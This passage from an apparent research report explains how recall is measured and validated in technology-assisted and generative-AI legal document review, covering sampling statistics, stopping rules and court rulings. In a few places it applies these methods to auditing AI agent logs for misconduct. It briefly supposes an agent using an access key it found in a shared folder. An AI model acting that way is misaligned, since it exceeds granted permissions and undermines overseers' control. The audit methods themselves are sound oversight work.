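| One archivist twice, legal hold | 81% | 89% |

If the reviewers mark different numbers of documents, recall and precision fall on either side of this value, as with Team A's 49% recall and 20% precision against the original production. The limit applies only to software that copies its teacher. A system can score higher if it happens to agree with the grader more than its teacher does. The 2009 software teams scored above Voorhees's limit, perhaps partly because they could ask the eventual grader what counted as relevant.

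Mistakes in the answer key distort measured recall even more when the target is rare. Suppose 50 of a million agent logs contain misconduct. A careful auditor reads them all, catches all 50, and wrongly marks one in every thousand harmless logs, so the answer key lists about 1,050 logs. A scanner that finds exactly the 50 real cases would then have a measured recall of less than 5%. In general, the measured recall of a perfect search equals the precision of the answer key.

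Something similar happened at TREC in 2009, where the best entries on four requests had recall below 20% in the first draft of the results and about 80% after the appeals. Other researchers attributed the change to bias among the first assessors, but Cormack and Grossman showed in 2017 that an ordinary rate of false positives could explain it, because the sample represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents. With either explanation, a second person could remove most of the problem by checking everything the first person marked as relevant, which takes little work if few items are relevant.

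Auditors of agents will encounter disagreements about definitions as well as simple mistakes. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether an agent broke a rule or solved a problem when it used an access key it found in a shared folder. The recall figure for "misconduct" would depend on whose judgments were treated as correct.

### Generative AI in 2026

*Prompting Change*, a law-review article by Keeling and colleagues, tested Relativity's generative AI tool on 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter. A preprint reported 89% recall and 85% precision, while the final version reported 83.9% recall and nearly the same precision. Because the tool was scored against human reviewers' decisions, the test shows that it usually agreed with them but cannot show that it was better. The results were more mixed when the tool also had to assign documents to particular legal issues.

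The law firm Redgrave, where Robert Keeling is a partner, ran the test described earlier on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry, this time with an answer key from an independent expert. The task was also harder than finding documents on a topic. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence of complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding federal requirements, not just mention opioid sales.

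One lawyer spent about 18 hours on the generative AI review. For the comparison, 24 people spent 1,123 hours reviewing documents that Relativity's older active-learning tool had selected. The expert then read 1,000 random documents without seeing either set of results and found 73 responsive. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from sampling only 1,000 documents.

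| | Generative AI tool | Older tool with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |

The generative tool found 64 of the expert's 73 documents, and the older tool with its reviewers found 47. The intervals for recall don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The generative tool also selected almost twice as many documents in total.

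In their reanalysis, Cormack and Grossman accept the numbers but dispute the comparison, because people made the final decisions in only one of the two reviews. The generative tool's lead disappears when both tools have the same final step, and Cormack and Grossman conclude that the tools are comparable.

Their point about the software seems right, but Redgrave's result still shows how the reviewers performed. The older tool gave the reviewers about 71 of the expert's 73 documents, but only about 9% of everything it selected was responsive by the expert's standard. The reviewers raised that share to 39% but lost a third of the responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman had simulated the same trade-off in 2017 with Voorhees's data. The software found 94% of the relevant documents on average, but only 55% remained after a simulated reviewer, using real assessors' decisions, made the final choice.

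It is harder to say whether Redgrave's reviewers were wrong. Their overlap with the expert was 32%. They rejected some documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. The generative tool's overlap with the expert was 42% on its strict setting and 28% on the liberal setting that produced the headline recall. Cormack and Grossman suggest that the scores may partly reflect how closely the prompt writer's idea of responsiveness happened to match the expert's. Outsiders cannot check this because Redgrave has not released the prompts.

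After the blind review, the expert also reconsidered 151 documents that he had rejected and the generative tool had accepted, this time with the tool's reasons available. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. Keeling interprets this as the tool helping the expert find documents he had missed. Cameron replies that the expert may have been persuaded rather than corrected, and that nobody checked whether he would also have changed his mind about any of the 73 documents he had originally marked responsive. If the ten changes are right, the expert had missed at least 12% of the responsive documents, the generative tool's recall was 89%, and the older process's was between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found.

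Cameron also reports that the human team had checked its own work by sampling the documents it had set aside. The check indicated 100% recall, but it could not detect the responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Like Blair and Maron's lawyers, the team had overestimated its recall, though by a smaller margin.

### Does software beat people?

The answer depends on which people, and on who marked the test.

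| Test | Comparison | Source of the answer key | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot | Two software teams and two professional teams | The original production | Researchers including a Verizon lawyer |
| Grossman and Cormack, TREC data | Two top software teams and paid or student reviewers | Reviewers' decisions, corrected by senior lawyers on appeal | Researchers including a member of one software team |
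| Cormack and Grossman, Virginia emails | Simulated software review and one archivist's full review | The same archivist, judging again | The software's designers |
| Keeling and colleagues, 1,600 documents | Generative AI tool and human reviewers | The human reviewers | Lawyers, with a client and a discovery vendor |
| Redgrave | Generative AI tool and 24 reviewers using an older tool | One independent expert | A law firm, with a review company |

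The evidence that software greatly reduces reading is stronger than the evidence that it finds more relevant documents. The people in these tests were mostly students or contract reviewers working through large numbers of documents, and no test compared software with a team of senior lawyers who had unlimited time. The test on the Virginia emails came closest to a comparison with a real expert. Christman's full review had 95% recall and 83% precision by his own later standard. CAL trained on his original decisions, with a second opinion wherever he and the software disagreed, would have had 93% recall and 88% precision. The difference in recall was not significant. CAL would have reduced reading by about 90% for the legal hold, but only 13% for archival records, because so many of the emails qualified.

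Most of these researchers had some stake in the result. Cormack and Grossman designed CAL and S-CAL, the version that learns from a sample, and both did well in their reanalysis of Redgrave's data. S-CAL was trained on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions. It roughly matched the generative tool and agreed with the expert more than those reviewers did, but this result comes from only one legal matter.

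Relativity sells both tools in the Redgrave test, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* cites the 98% reduction in review hours to promote the newer one. Keeling published his account of the findings on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi, which supplied the human reviewers, describes its role as neutral in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). It adds that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study, which helps guard against their trying harder or less hard than usual. Redgrave also gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, which allowed people outside the firm to discover that the two recall figures measured different tasks.

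Sellers' own figures are harder to use. A press release on Business Wire reports average estimated recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7% over ten reviews for Syllo, another AI review system, and estimated recall of 100% in several others. Those estimates may be accurate, but Redgrave's human team also had estimated recall of 100%, and only an independent reading of 1,000 random documents showed that the expert would have put it at 64%.

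## How can anyone know what a search missed?

A random sample can give an unbiased estimate of what a search missed, but only under conditions that are easy to break. Redgrave's reviewers overestimated their recall because their sample left out the documents they had read and wrongly rejected.

### From six documents to a recall figure

Suppose a company has a million documents and receives a request about its pricing. The software selects 60,000 documents, and lawyers read them all and mark 42,000 as relevant. The other 940,000 form the excluded set. The team draws 3,000 of those at random, reads them and finds six relevant ones. The estimate takes three steps:

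- Elusion: 6 / 3,000 = 0.2%
- Documents missed: 0.2% × 940,000 = 1,880
- Recall: 42,000 / (42,000 + 1,880) = 95.7%

Another random sample of 3,000 might have contained three relevant documents, or ten. If the true elusion is p, the chance of exactly k hits in a sample of n is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The exact binomial interval works backwards from this formula. Its upper end is the highest p at which a sample would still contain six or fewer hits 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the lowest p at which a sample would contain six or more hits 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way include the true value for at least 95% of the samples a team could draw.

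For six hits in 3,000, the interval for elusion runs from 0.073% to 0.435%. That means the pricing search missed between about 690 and 4,090 documents, and its recall was between 91.1% and 98.4%. Even the low end of that recall range is a good result.

The plus-or-minus margin used in opinion polls is unreliable when a sample contains few relevant documents, and when it contains none, the usual formula gives a margin of zero. Lawyers often ask for a sample of about 2,400 documents because an online calculator gives a margin of error of ±2% for that size. Grossman and Cormack call this a fallacy. The 2% is a share of the whole pool, which for the pricing search would be ±18,800 documents, ten times the estimated number of misses. The real margin is usually much narrower when relevant documents are rare, but reviewers can't calculate it until they have read the sample.

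### A sample with no hits

If a share p of the excluded set is relevant, a randomly drawn document is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all irrelevant with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest elusion that is still plausible after a sample with no hits, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A team that reads 300 excluded documents and finds no relevant ones can say with 95% confidence that elusion is below about 1%. If it reads 3,000 and still finds none, the bound falls to about 0.1%.

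Suppose the same company receives a second request, about a bribe. The software selects only 1,000 documents, of which 700 are relevant, and a sample of 3,000 from the other 999,000 contains no relevant documents. The best single estimate of recall is 100%. But by the rule of three, as many as one in 1,000 of the excluded documents could be relevant. By the exact calculation, the software could have missed up to 997 relevant documents, so recall could be as low as 700 / (700 + 997), or 41%.

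| | Pricing search | Bribery search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 42,000 | 700 |
| Hits in a sample of 3,000 | 6 | 0 |
| Estimated elusion | 0.2% | 0% |
| Highest plausible elusion | 0.43% | 0.10% |
| Most documents plausibly missed | 4,090 | 997 |
| Lowest plausible recall | 91% | 41% |

The bribery search has better elusion figures than the other search, but a much weaker guarantee on recall. Elusion compares the missed documents with the huge number left unread, while recall compares them with the documents the search found. When a search finds only 700 documents, missing even a thousandth of the unread ones is enough for the missed documents to outnumber those found.

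The two columns use slightly different standards. The bribery column uses a one-sided 95% limit, which is natural when the lower end of the interval is zero anyway. The pricing column uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, as Grossman and Cormack do. Their standard changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7, so they say that 1,600 documents with no hits limit elusion to 0.23%, rather than the 0.19% a one-sided limit would give. By their standard, recall in the bribery search could be as low as 36%.

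The sample would have to be much larger to help. To show that the bribery search had at least 75% recall, the team would have to read about 12,700 excluded documents without finding a relevant one. To show at least 90%, it would have to read about 37,600.

### Two limits on any audit

In a July 2026 paper, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without further assumptions, people cannot learn about a search's misses from the documents they have already read, although that would take much less work. They also prove how much reading of excluded documents an audit needs.

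The first proof compares two collections that contain the same documents. The software selects the same documents from each, and those documents have the same labels. The excluded documents are all irrelevant in one collection and all relevant in the other. An auditor who reads only selected documents sees the same evidence in both cases, and so must report the same upper limit on the number of relevant documents missed. To be correct for the second collection, that limit must be at least the number of excluded documents. For the pricing search, the auditor could say only that the software missed no more than 940,000 documents.

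Nobody expects a real collection to look like the second one, but the proof shows that any smaller limit must come from an assumption about the unread documents. Lawyers commonly assume that the software ranks documents well enough that, if relevant ones have become scarce near the top of the list, there can't be many further down. This is often true, but it fails for documents unlike anything the software has learned from, such as the complaint about beige units that were "cooking" in the heater example.

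The second proof concerns an auditor who wants to rule out m or more missed documents among N excluded ones. If the excluded set contains no relevant documents, a useful audit should usually pass the search. Now suppose that m of the excluded documents, picked at random, are made relevant without the auditor's knowledge. If the auditor reads T excluded documents, the chance of reading any of the altered ones is at most mT/N. An auditor who reads none of them sees exactly what they would have seen before the change, so they pass the search again, this time wrongly. Wrong passes are rare only if mT/N is at least close to 1, so T must be at least close to N/m.

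More exactly, the average number of excluded documents the auditor must read, when there is nothing to find, is at least

(1 − β − δ) × N/m

where δ is the accepted chance of passing a bad search and β is the accepted chance of failing a perfect one. With both at 5%, the minimum is 0.9 × N/m. An ordinary random sample with no hits needs about 3 × N/m. A cleverer design could therefore cut the reading by 70% at the very most. The minimum holds even if the auditor reads the whole selected set as well, and chooses each new document in the light of all the earlier ones.

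| Misses to rule out among 940,000 excluded documents | Minimum for any audit | Random sample with no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 846 | 2,812 |
| 100 or more | 8,460 | 27,743 |
| 10 or more | 84,600 | 243,334 |
| 1 or more | 846,000 | 893,000 |

Sampling saves a lot of reading in the top row but almost none in the bottom row, so it is little help to an auditor looking for a single agent log.

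These limits hold for an auditor who assumes nothing about where the misses are. The auditor would probably find misses sooner by reading more of the documents that the software nearly selected. But this would not reduce the reading needed to rule out misses elsewhere, because the misses might all be among the documents that the software ranked lowest.

### Sampling every pile

The 96% recall for the pricing search was calculated as if the lawyers' decisions were all correct. The calculation counts as relevant all 42,000 documents they accepted and leaves out the 18,000 they read and rejected. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises sellers and commentators who suggest that only the software needs validation, while keyword culling and manual review stay exempt "as they have always been".

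Grossman and Cormack propose sampling each pile separately. They spend the customary 2,400 documents on 400 that the reviewers accepted, 400 that the reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. A team that culled by keyword first would add 1,600 of the culled documents. For the pricing search, the results might look like this:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
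|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by lawyers | 42,000 | 400 | 280 | 29,400 |
| Read and rejected by lawyers | 18,000 | 400 | 40 | 1,800 |
| Excluded by software | 940,000 | 1,600 | 3 | 1,763 |

Estimated recall for the whole process is 29,400 out of 32,963, or 89%. The lawyers missed about as many relevant documents as the software did, and an elusion test of the software's exclusions alone would not have detected the lawyers' misses. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last row, where the sample contained only three relevant documents. The exact interval for that row alone runs from about 360 to 5,140 missed documents, which would put recall between 81% and 93%.

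Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a more cautious method, which combines the lowest plausible number of relevant sentences found with the highest plausible number missed. In their example, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor reads 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, then reads 300 of the excluded ones and finds none. With 95% confidence overall, the search found at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so its recall is at least 85%. If two of the 300 had been relevant, that lower bound would have been 75%.

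A team can also sample the whole collection at once, as Redgrave's expert did by reading 1,000 random documents. The sample then includes found and missed documents in their natural proportions, and the same person judges them all. But only the relevant documents help to measure recall. The expert judged 73 to be relevant, so the interval for the human process was wide, from 52% to 75%. Halving its width would require reading about 4,000 documents, to get about four times as many relevant ones.

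### Knowing when to stop

The audits described so far begin after the search is finished. With continuous active learning (CAL), the team can stop after any batch, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) distinguishes heuristic rules, which rely on how reviews usually go, from certification rules, which use a random sample to support a statistical guarantee.

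Reviewers commonly stop when new batches contain few relevant documents. With the popular knee method, they plot relevant documents found against documents read and look for the point where the curve bends and flattens. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) proposes a rule called Quant, which estimates the total number of relevant documents by fitting a statistical model to the review's progress. In the paper's tests, a version that allowed for the model's uncertainty had the smallest average squared error in recall at the stopping point. The estimate still depends on the model's assumption about documents that nobody has read.

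A certification rule relies on a random sample that people label before the review starts. The team then tracks how many of the sample's relevant documents CAL finds. Lewis and colleagues prove that the obvious, widely used version of this rule stops the review too early on average. If the target is 80% recall, that version stops as soon as CAL has found 80% of the sample's relevant documents.

Suppose the sample contains ten relevant documents and the rule stops the review when CAL finds the eighth, which puts estimated recall at 80%. Ten randomly placed documents divide the full run of relevant documents into eleven gaps of equal average size, so the eighth comes, on average, 8/11 of the way through. Average recall is therefore 73%, and the review falls short of its 80% target about 68% of the time. The estimate is too high on average because the team checks it repeatedly and stops as soon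 as it reaches 80%, just after one more sampled document has raised it from 70%.

Waiting for the ninth document raises average recall to 82%. A team that wants 95% confidence of reaching 80% recall needs a stricter rule and a larger sample. With 14 relevant documents in the sample, it has to find all 14. If the review had reached only 80% recall, the chance of its having found every one would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 documents the chance would be 5.5%, which is just too high. Larger samples leave room for some misses:

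| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Small samples increase the total work in many reviews, because the last few relevant documents are usually the hardest for the software to find. Lewis and colleagues tested the rule 100 times on each of nine topics in a standard text collection. On one topic, the worst run with a sample of 14 relevant documents required 14 times as much review as the worst run with a sample of 30. The exception was a topic where only 0.24% of documents were relevant. People had to read about 410 irrelevant documents to find each relevant one for the sample, so the smallest sample required the least work overall.

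Cormack and Grossman had already proposed a rule of this kind, in which the review continues until it has found ten randomly chosen relevant documents. Lewis and colleagues confirm that the rule meets its target of 70% recall with 95% confidence, and in fact achieves about 74% at that confidence level. Its weakness is that the review must find all ten documents, so one wrong label in the sample could keep people reading for a very long time.

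Another shortcut, the countdown method, estimates the total number of relevant documents from an initial sample and stops the review when it has found that many. If the estimate is 50,000 but only 44,000 relevant documents exist, the team will read the entire collection without reaching its goal. If 60,000 exist, the team will stop at 83% recall and report 100%.

Repeated elusion tests have the same bias as repeated checks of recall. Teams often run CAL until it finds few new relevant documents, sample the excluded set, and accept the search if the sample contains no relevant documents. If it does contain some, they add those to the training set, continue the review and test again. Suppose a bad search has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the extra training barely improves it. Its chance of passing at least one of five tests is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

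A team can correct for this by deciding in advance how many tests it will allow. With a limit of five, it could accept a 1% risk of error in each, which keeps the total at or below 5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 4.6, so each sample has to be about 50% larger. Each test also needs a fresh sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that once a team has used a set of labels to improve a search, it can no longer use them to certify that search.

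### Blind judges

All these calculations also depend on somebody labelling the sampled documents correctly. To allow for a judge who overlooks some relevant documents, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper limit on elusion by the share of relevant documents that the judge can be relied on to recognise. If that share is 70%, the bribery search could have missed up to 1,424 relevant documents instead of 997, and recall could be as low as 33%, even if all 700 documents it found are relevant.

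A reviewer who knows where a document came from is likely to judge its relevance less accurately. Someone who reads 3,000 documents that the software has rejected will expect them to be irrelevant, and will probably pay less attention after the first few hundred. Any relevant documents they overlook make the search seem more complete than it was. If they recognised only three of the six relevant documents in the pricing sample, estimated recall would rise from 96% to 98%. Grossman and Cormack cite several experiments in which knowing a document's source, or the order in which documents appeared, influenced people's judgments. They recommend shuffling the samples from all the piles together and giving them to a reviewer who doesn't know how the software or earlier reviewers labelled any document.

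The judge should also be independent of the review. Grossman and Cormack imagine a team that takes its own labels, changes 30% of the relevant ones to irrelevant, and measures the result against the originals. The team would report 70% recall. An independent judge typically agrees with about 70% of a competent reviewer's relevant labels, so recall measured by such a judge would be at most 49%. Real teams do a less blatant version of this when the same people's decisions train the software, determine when the review ends and provide the labels used to measure recall.

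In their 2024 work on unbiased validation, Cormack and colleagues build blind judgments into the review so that a team can fairly compare its recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything. They present two ways to do this, illustrated with litigation over the accounts of a major insurance company that collapsed.

A software-assisted review's recall means little until it is compared with a human reviewer's. Suppose an independent judge marks 200 documents in a random sample as relevant, and the software-assisted review found 140 of them, a recall of 70%. If a second qualified reviewer, who read the same sample without knowing the software's labels, also marked only 140 of the 200, then the software-assisted review did as well as a full human reading would have done, and much of the missing 30% is disagreement about what counts as relevant. If the second reviewer had marked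 180, the same 70% would be a bad result. The judge doesn't have to be infallible for either conclusion to hold, but the comparison would not detect a kind of document that everyone involved overlooks.

Experienced professionals need such checks too. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed experienced barristers reviewing documents for a major case in the Irish courts (*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*). They noticed several unusual patterns of behaviour that might have had a significant effect if nobody had identified and controlled them.

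Recall counts every relevant document equally, even when it is measured blind, independently and with a good sample. Grossman and Cormack warn that most relevant documents in a typical case resemble one another and may be only marginally important, while a few unusual ones matter a great deal. A search could find all the routine documents, miss the unusual ones and still have excellent recall. They therefore advise teams to read the relevant documents that the sample shows were missed, looking for anything new or important, and to run extra keyword searches through the excluded set for the kinds of document the software is most likely to overlook. They compare this to how accountants choose items for an audit, and recommend it especially when relevant documents are rare. Finding an important document this way can show that a search failed, but finding none does not limit how many could remain.

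## What have courts accepted as good enough?

American judges ask whether a search was reasonable and whether its cost was proportionate to the case. They treat estimates of recall as evidence on those questions, but courts have not set a minimum recall that every document review must reach. Some of their orders, however, are specific about sample sizes, training rounds and who gets to see the results.

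### The first approval

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, was the first judge to approve TAR, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012). Magistrate judges handle pretrial matters such as discovery, and district judges can overrule them. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for discrimination over pay and promotion. Both sides agreed that MSL could use predictive coding to search about three million emails, but they disagreed about how.

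MSL wanted to train the software, review the 40,000 highest-ranked documents at an estimated $5 each, and stop there. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents the software would rank below the 40,000th. He said he would decide where to draw the line after seeing the results. The protocol he approved had five steps:

1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection, the customary size for a ±2% margin of error.
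2. They label more training documents, which they find mainly with keywords. These include 4,000 hits on keywords that the plaintiffs suggested.
3. The software looks for similar documents, and the lawyers label at least 500 of its suggestions. They do this seven times, or fewer if a round changes the predicted number of relevant documents by less than 5% and turns up no new highly relevant ones.
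4. They label another 2,399 documents, chosen at random from those the software has excluded.
5. They read everything the software predicts to be relevant, and hand over what is relevant and not privileged.

MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents its lawyers labelled in the first four steps, including the irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs could dispute any label and ask the judge to rule on it.

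The protocol did not specify how many relevant documents the sample in step 4 could contain before the search counted as a failure. The plaintiffs objected that Peck was "kicking the can down the road". Peck replied that the answer depended on which documents turned up. One highly relevant email might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. He also wanted to know how big the lawsuit would become before deciding how much searching it justified.

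His answer makes sense for a lawsuit, but it left the plaintiffs without a guarantee. If the software selected 40,000 emails and the sample in step 4 contained nothing relevant, the excluded set could still have held about 3,700 relevant emails, by the rule of three.

The plaintiffs also argued that MSL's lawyers could not certify their production as "complete and correct", as Rule 26 seemed to require. Peck answered that those words apply only to the evidence each side must volunteer at the start of a case. A lawyer responding to the other side's requests certifies only that they made a reasonable inquiry, and with three million emails no lawyer using any method could honestly certify more. The plaintiffs also wanted Peck to test the software under Rule 702, which keeps unreliable expert testimony away from juries. He replied that this rule governs evidence at trial, where an email's admissibility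 depends on the email itself, not on how somebody found it. On that view, nobody has to prove that TAR software is scientifically reliable before using it in discovery.

Peck gave five reasons for his approval: the parties' agreement, the number of emails, the software's superiority to the alternatives, its cost, and MSL's openness about the process. The evidence for superiority was weaker than he suggested. He called it a "myth" that manual review is the gold standard, citing Roitblat and colleagues' inconclusive test and Grossman and Cormack's comparison, which covered only two top software teams. But nobody was going to pay people to read three million emails, so keyword search was the realistic alternative. In this collection, the word "training" alone matched 165,208 documents.

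District Judge Andrew Carter upheld Peck's orders in April 2012. According to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*, a legal blog's account of the ruling, Carter could overturn them only if they were "clearly erroneous or contrary to law". He thought calling the method unreliable at that stage was speculative, and said the plaintiffs could return to court if the method didn't work or the sample proved too small. Neither judge had yet seen how well the software performed on MSL's emails.

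### From permission to routine

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (2015), Peck described it as "black letter law", meaning beyond dispute, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. He cited nine decisions from the intervening years. In one, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia state court approved TAR in April 2012. In another, *Dynamo Holdings* (2014), the US Tax Court compared choosing between software and people to choosing between a paralegal and a senior lawyer, which courts leave to the party doing the review. The tax authority could come back to court if it believed the results were incomplete and could support that belief.

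Courts showed the same deference to parties that did not want to use TAR, or wanted to use it in their own way. In the Biomet litigation over hip implants (2013), the manufacturer had culled its documents by keyword before applying TAR, and had spent over $1 million. The court refused to make it change its approach. Peck thought it unclear what a court would do if the requesting party objected before the responding party had spent any money. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that in Hyles v. City of New York (2016), he treated the choice of method as belonging to the responding party.

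In 2012, a Delaware judge in what is known as the Hooters case told both sides to use predictive coding or explain why not, although neither had asked for it. The parties eventually agreed that only the defendant would use it, because the plaintiff had too few documents for it to save much money.

In *Rio Tinto*, Peck also wrote that it was "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review". He feared that parties would avoid TAR if arguing about it cost more than it saved. This principle treats the methods equally, but the standard is low because lawyers had seldom measured what keywords and manual review missed. Courts could also have treated the methods equally by raising the standard for the older ones. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* quotes a 2012 opinion in which Judge Shira Scheindlin came close to this, writing that the FBI would have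 been wise to check a manual review with a few tests using sophisticated search techniques.

The protocol in *Rio Tinto* shows how loose an accepted test could be. Rio Tinto planned to sample the documents that its software had labelled non-responsive and end its review when the share of errors was "within the margin of error". If that meant the 2% margin defined elsewhere in the protocol, the software could have wrongly excluded nearly 20,000 documents out of a million and still passed. Peck called the protocol "somewhat vague and generic" but approved it because both sides had agreed to it.

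Courts outside the United States relied on much of the same research. In Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property (2016), an English court quoted an Irish judgment, Irish Bank Resolution v. Quinn, which had found TAR at least as accurate as manual review and probably more accurate. An Australian court quoted the same Irish judgment later that year. The Irish judge had cited averages from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison of software with human reviewers, as the passage in their collection shows. Approval by courts in four countries is therefore weaker support for TAR than four separate assessments of the evidence would be.

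### The Broiler Chicken test

The most detailed of these orders on validation came from an antitrust case against chicken producers. *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) required the same kind of test for TAR and for fully manual review. Jeffrey Gilbert was the magistrate judge in Chicago. Maura Grossman, whose research with Cormack comes up throughout this subject, was the special master, an expert the court appoints to manage part of a case.

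Once a party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it draws a random sample of 3,000 documents from three piles. The sample sizes in the table come from the order, and the other numbers are invented.

| Pile | Sample | Documents in pile | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 500 | 50,000 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Read and rejected by a person | 500 | 30,000 | 50 | 3,000 |
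| Excluded by TAR, unread | 2,000 | 920,000 | 20 | 9,200 |

Estimated recall is 45,000 out of 57,200, or 79%. Sampling error in the last row alone could put the figure anywhere between about 72% and 84%. A manual review has no third pile, and its second sample grows to 2,500.

The party mixes the 3,000 documents and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer doesn't know which pile a document came from or how anyone labelled it before. Gilbert's order allowed the lawyer to be someone who had worked on the original review, so the test was blind but not necessarily independent.

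The other side then receives a list of all 3,000 documents with their new labels, the recall estimate, and a copy of every non-privileged responsive document in the sample that the review had missed. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected and excluded piles still hold a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the producing party continues the review and repeats the test as needed. The special master settles any disagreement.

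An appendix describes recall of around 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review. Recall alone does not determine whether a review is adequate, whether it falls below, within or above that range. Adequacy also depends on how many documents the review missed and whether they contain anything new or important. A federal order in another case repeated this wording in 2020.

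The 70% to 80% range applies to a blind test by a knowledgeable lawyer, so a team that reports 75% against its own earlier labels has met an easier standard.

The order treats the collection as adequate after the parties have culled it by keyword, so the recall estimate leaves out anything the keywords removed. Gilbert partly addressed this by letting the requesting party propose a limited number of people whose email would go to the software without a keyword cull.

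Most of this procedure would work on agent logs. An auditor could mix logs that a scanner flagged and staff confirmed, logs that it flagged but staff dismissed, and logs that it passed, then give them to someone who doesn't know which is which. The sample of 2,000 excluded items is harder to apply, because it suits a search in which thousands of relevant items might be missing.

### Generative AI review in court

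LinkedIn subscribers are suing the company for allegedly monopolising the market for professional social networking. In May 2026, LinkedIn told them that it would run 25 search strings on its employees' files and give the resulting 204,444 documents to aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool. The tool would make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and people would check samples from each category it assigned.

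In Schulte v. LinkedIn, the subscribers asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the keyword cull and make LinkedIn run the tool on the complete files of all 19 designated employees. They also asked for error metrics, including elusion estimates and the number of people checking the tool's work. She refused each request in an order she signed on 30 June 2026.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. On the cull, Beeler noted that the subscribers had not shown that any search string was too narrow. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so processing everything would be a substantial burden. She cited Biomet, among other decisions, for the practice of culling first, and told the two sides to discuss the search strings.

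Beeler treated the request for error metrics as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched. Courts disfavour such inquiries unless the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency in what it received, and Beeler did not consider the number of documents such a deficiency. The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose any use of TAR to filter documents. Beeler considered aiR a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had already done more than the agreement required.

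The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes that the court treated generative tools no differently from older TAR. ComplexDiscovery reports that Peck, who now works at the firm, and a colleague describe the ruling as the first federal decision to accept the use of generative AI to make the final judgment on whether documents are responsive. The court did accept this use, but the subscribers never challenged that part of LinkedIn's plan, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was sound. Her order also doesn't bind other courts.

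The ruling also requires requesting parties to show that something is missing before they can get an elusion estimate, which is one of the main ways to find out whether anything is missing. ComplexDiscovery suggests that they compare what they receive with other sources and look for missing people or email threads. This can work when they already have some of the correspondence, but it helps little with documents that nobody on their side has seen.

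In Gormsen v. Meta (December 2025), the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. It found the technology acceptable as a supplement to human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case that complex.

### A sample of the training documents

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, granted part of what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted in FTC v. Uber. The case concerned conventional TAR with a recall target of 75%. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was a quarter of the way through. The FTC calculated that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber expected about 156,000, because its progress estimate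 had left out Slack messages.

The FTC asked Hixson to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%. He refused because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away, so his ruling doesn't establish that 75% was enough.

But Hixson did order Uber to hand over 300 random non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first training set. The reviewers had marked only about 10% of that set responsive. Uber thought this was because its search terms were broad, and the FTC thought Uber's reviewers were too strict. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote. A New York court had ordered a sample of the same size in Winfield v. City of New York (2017).

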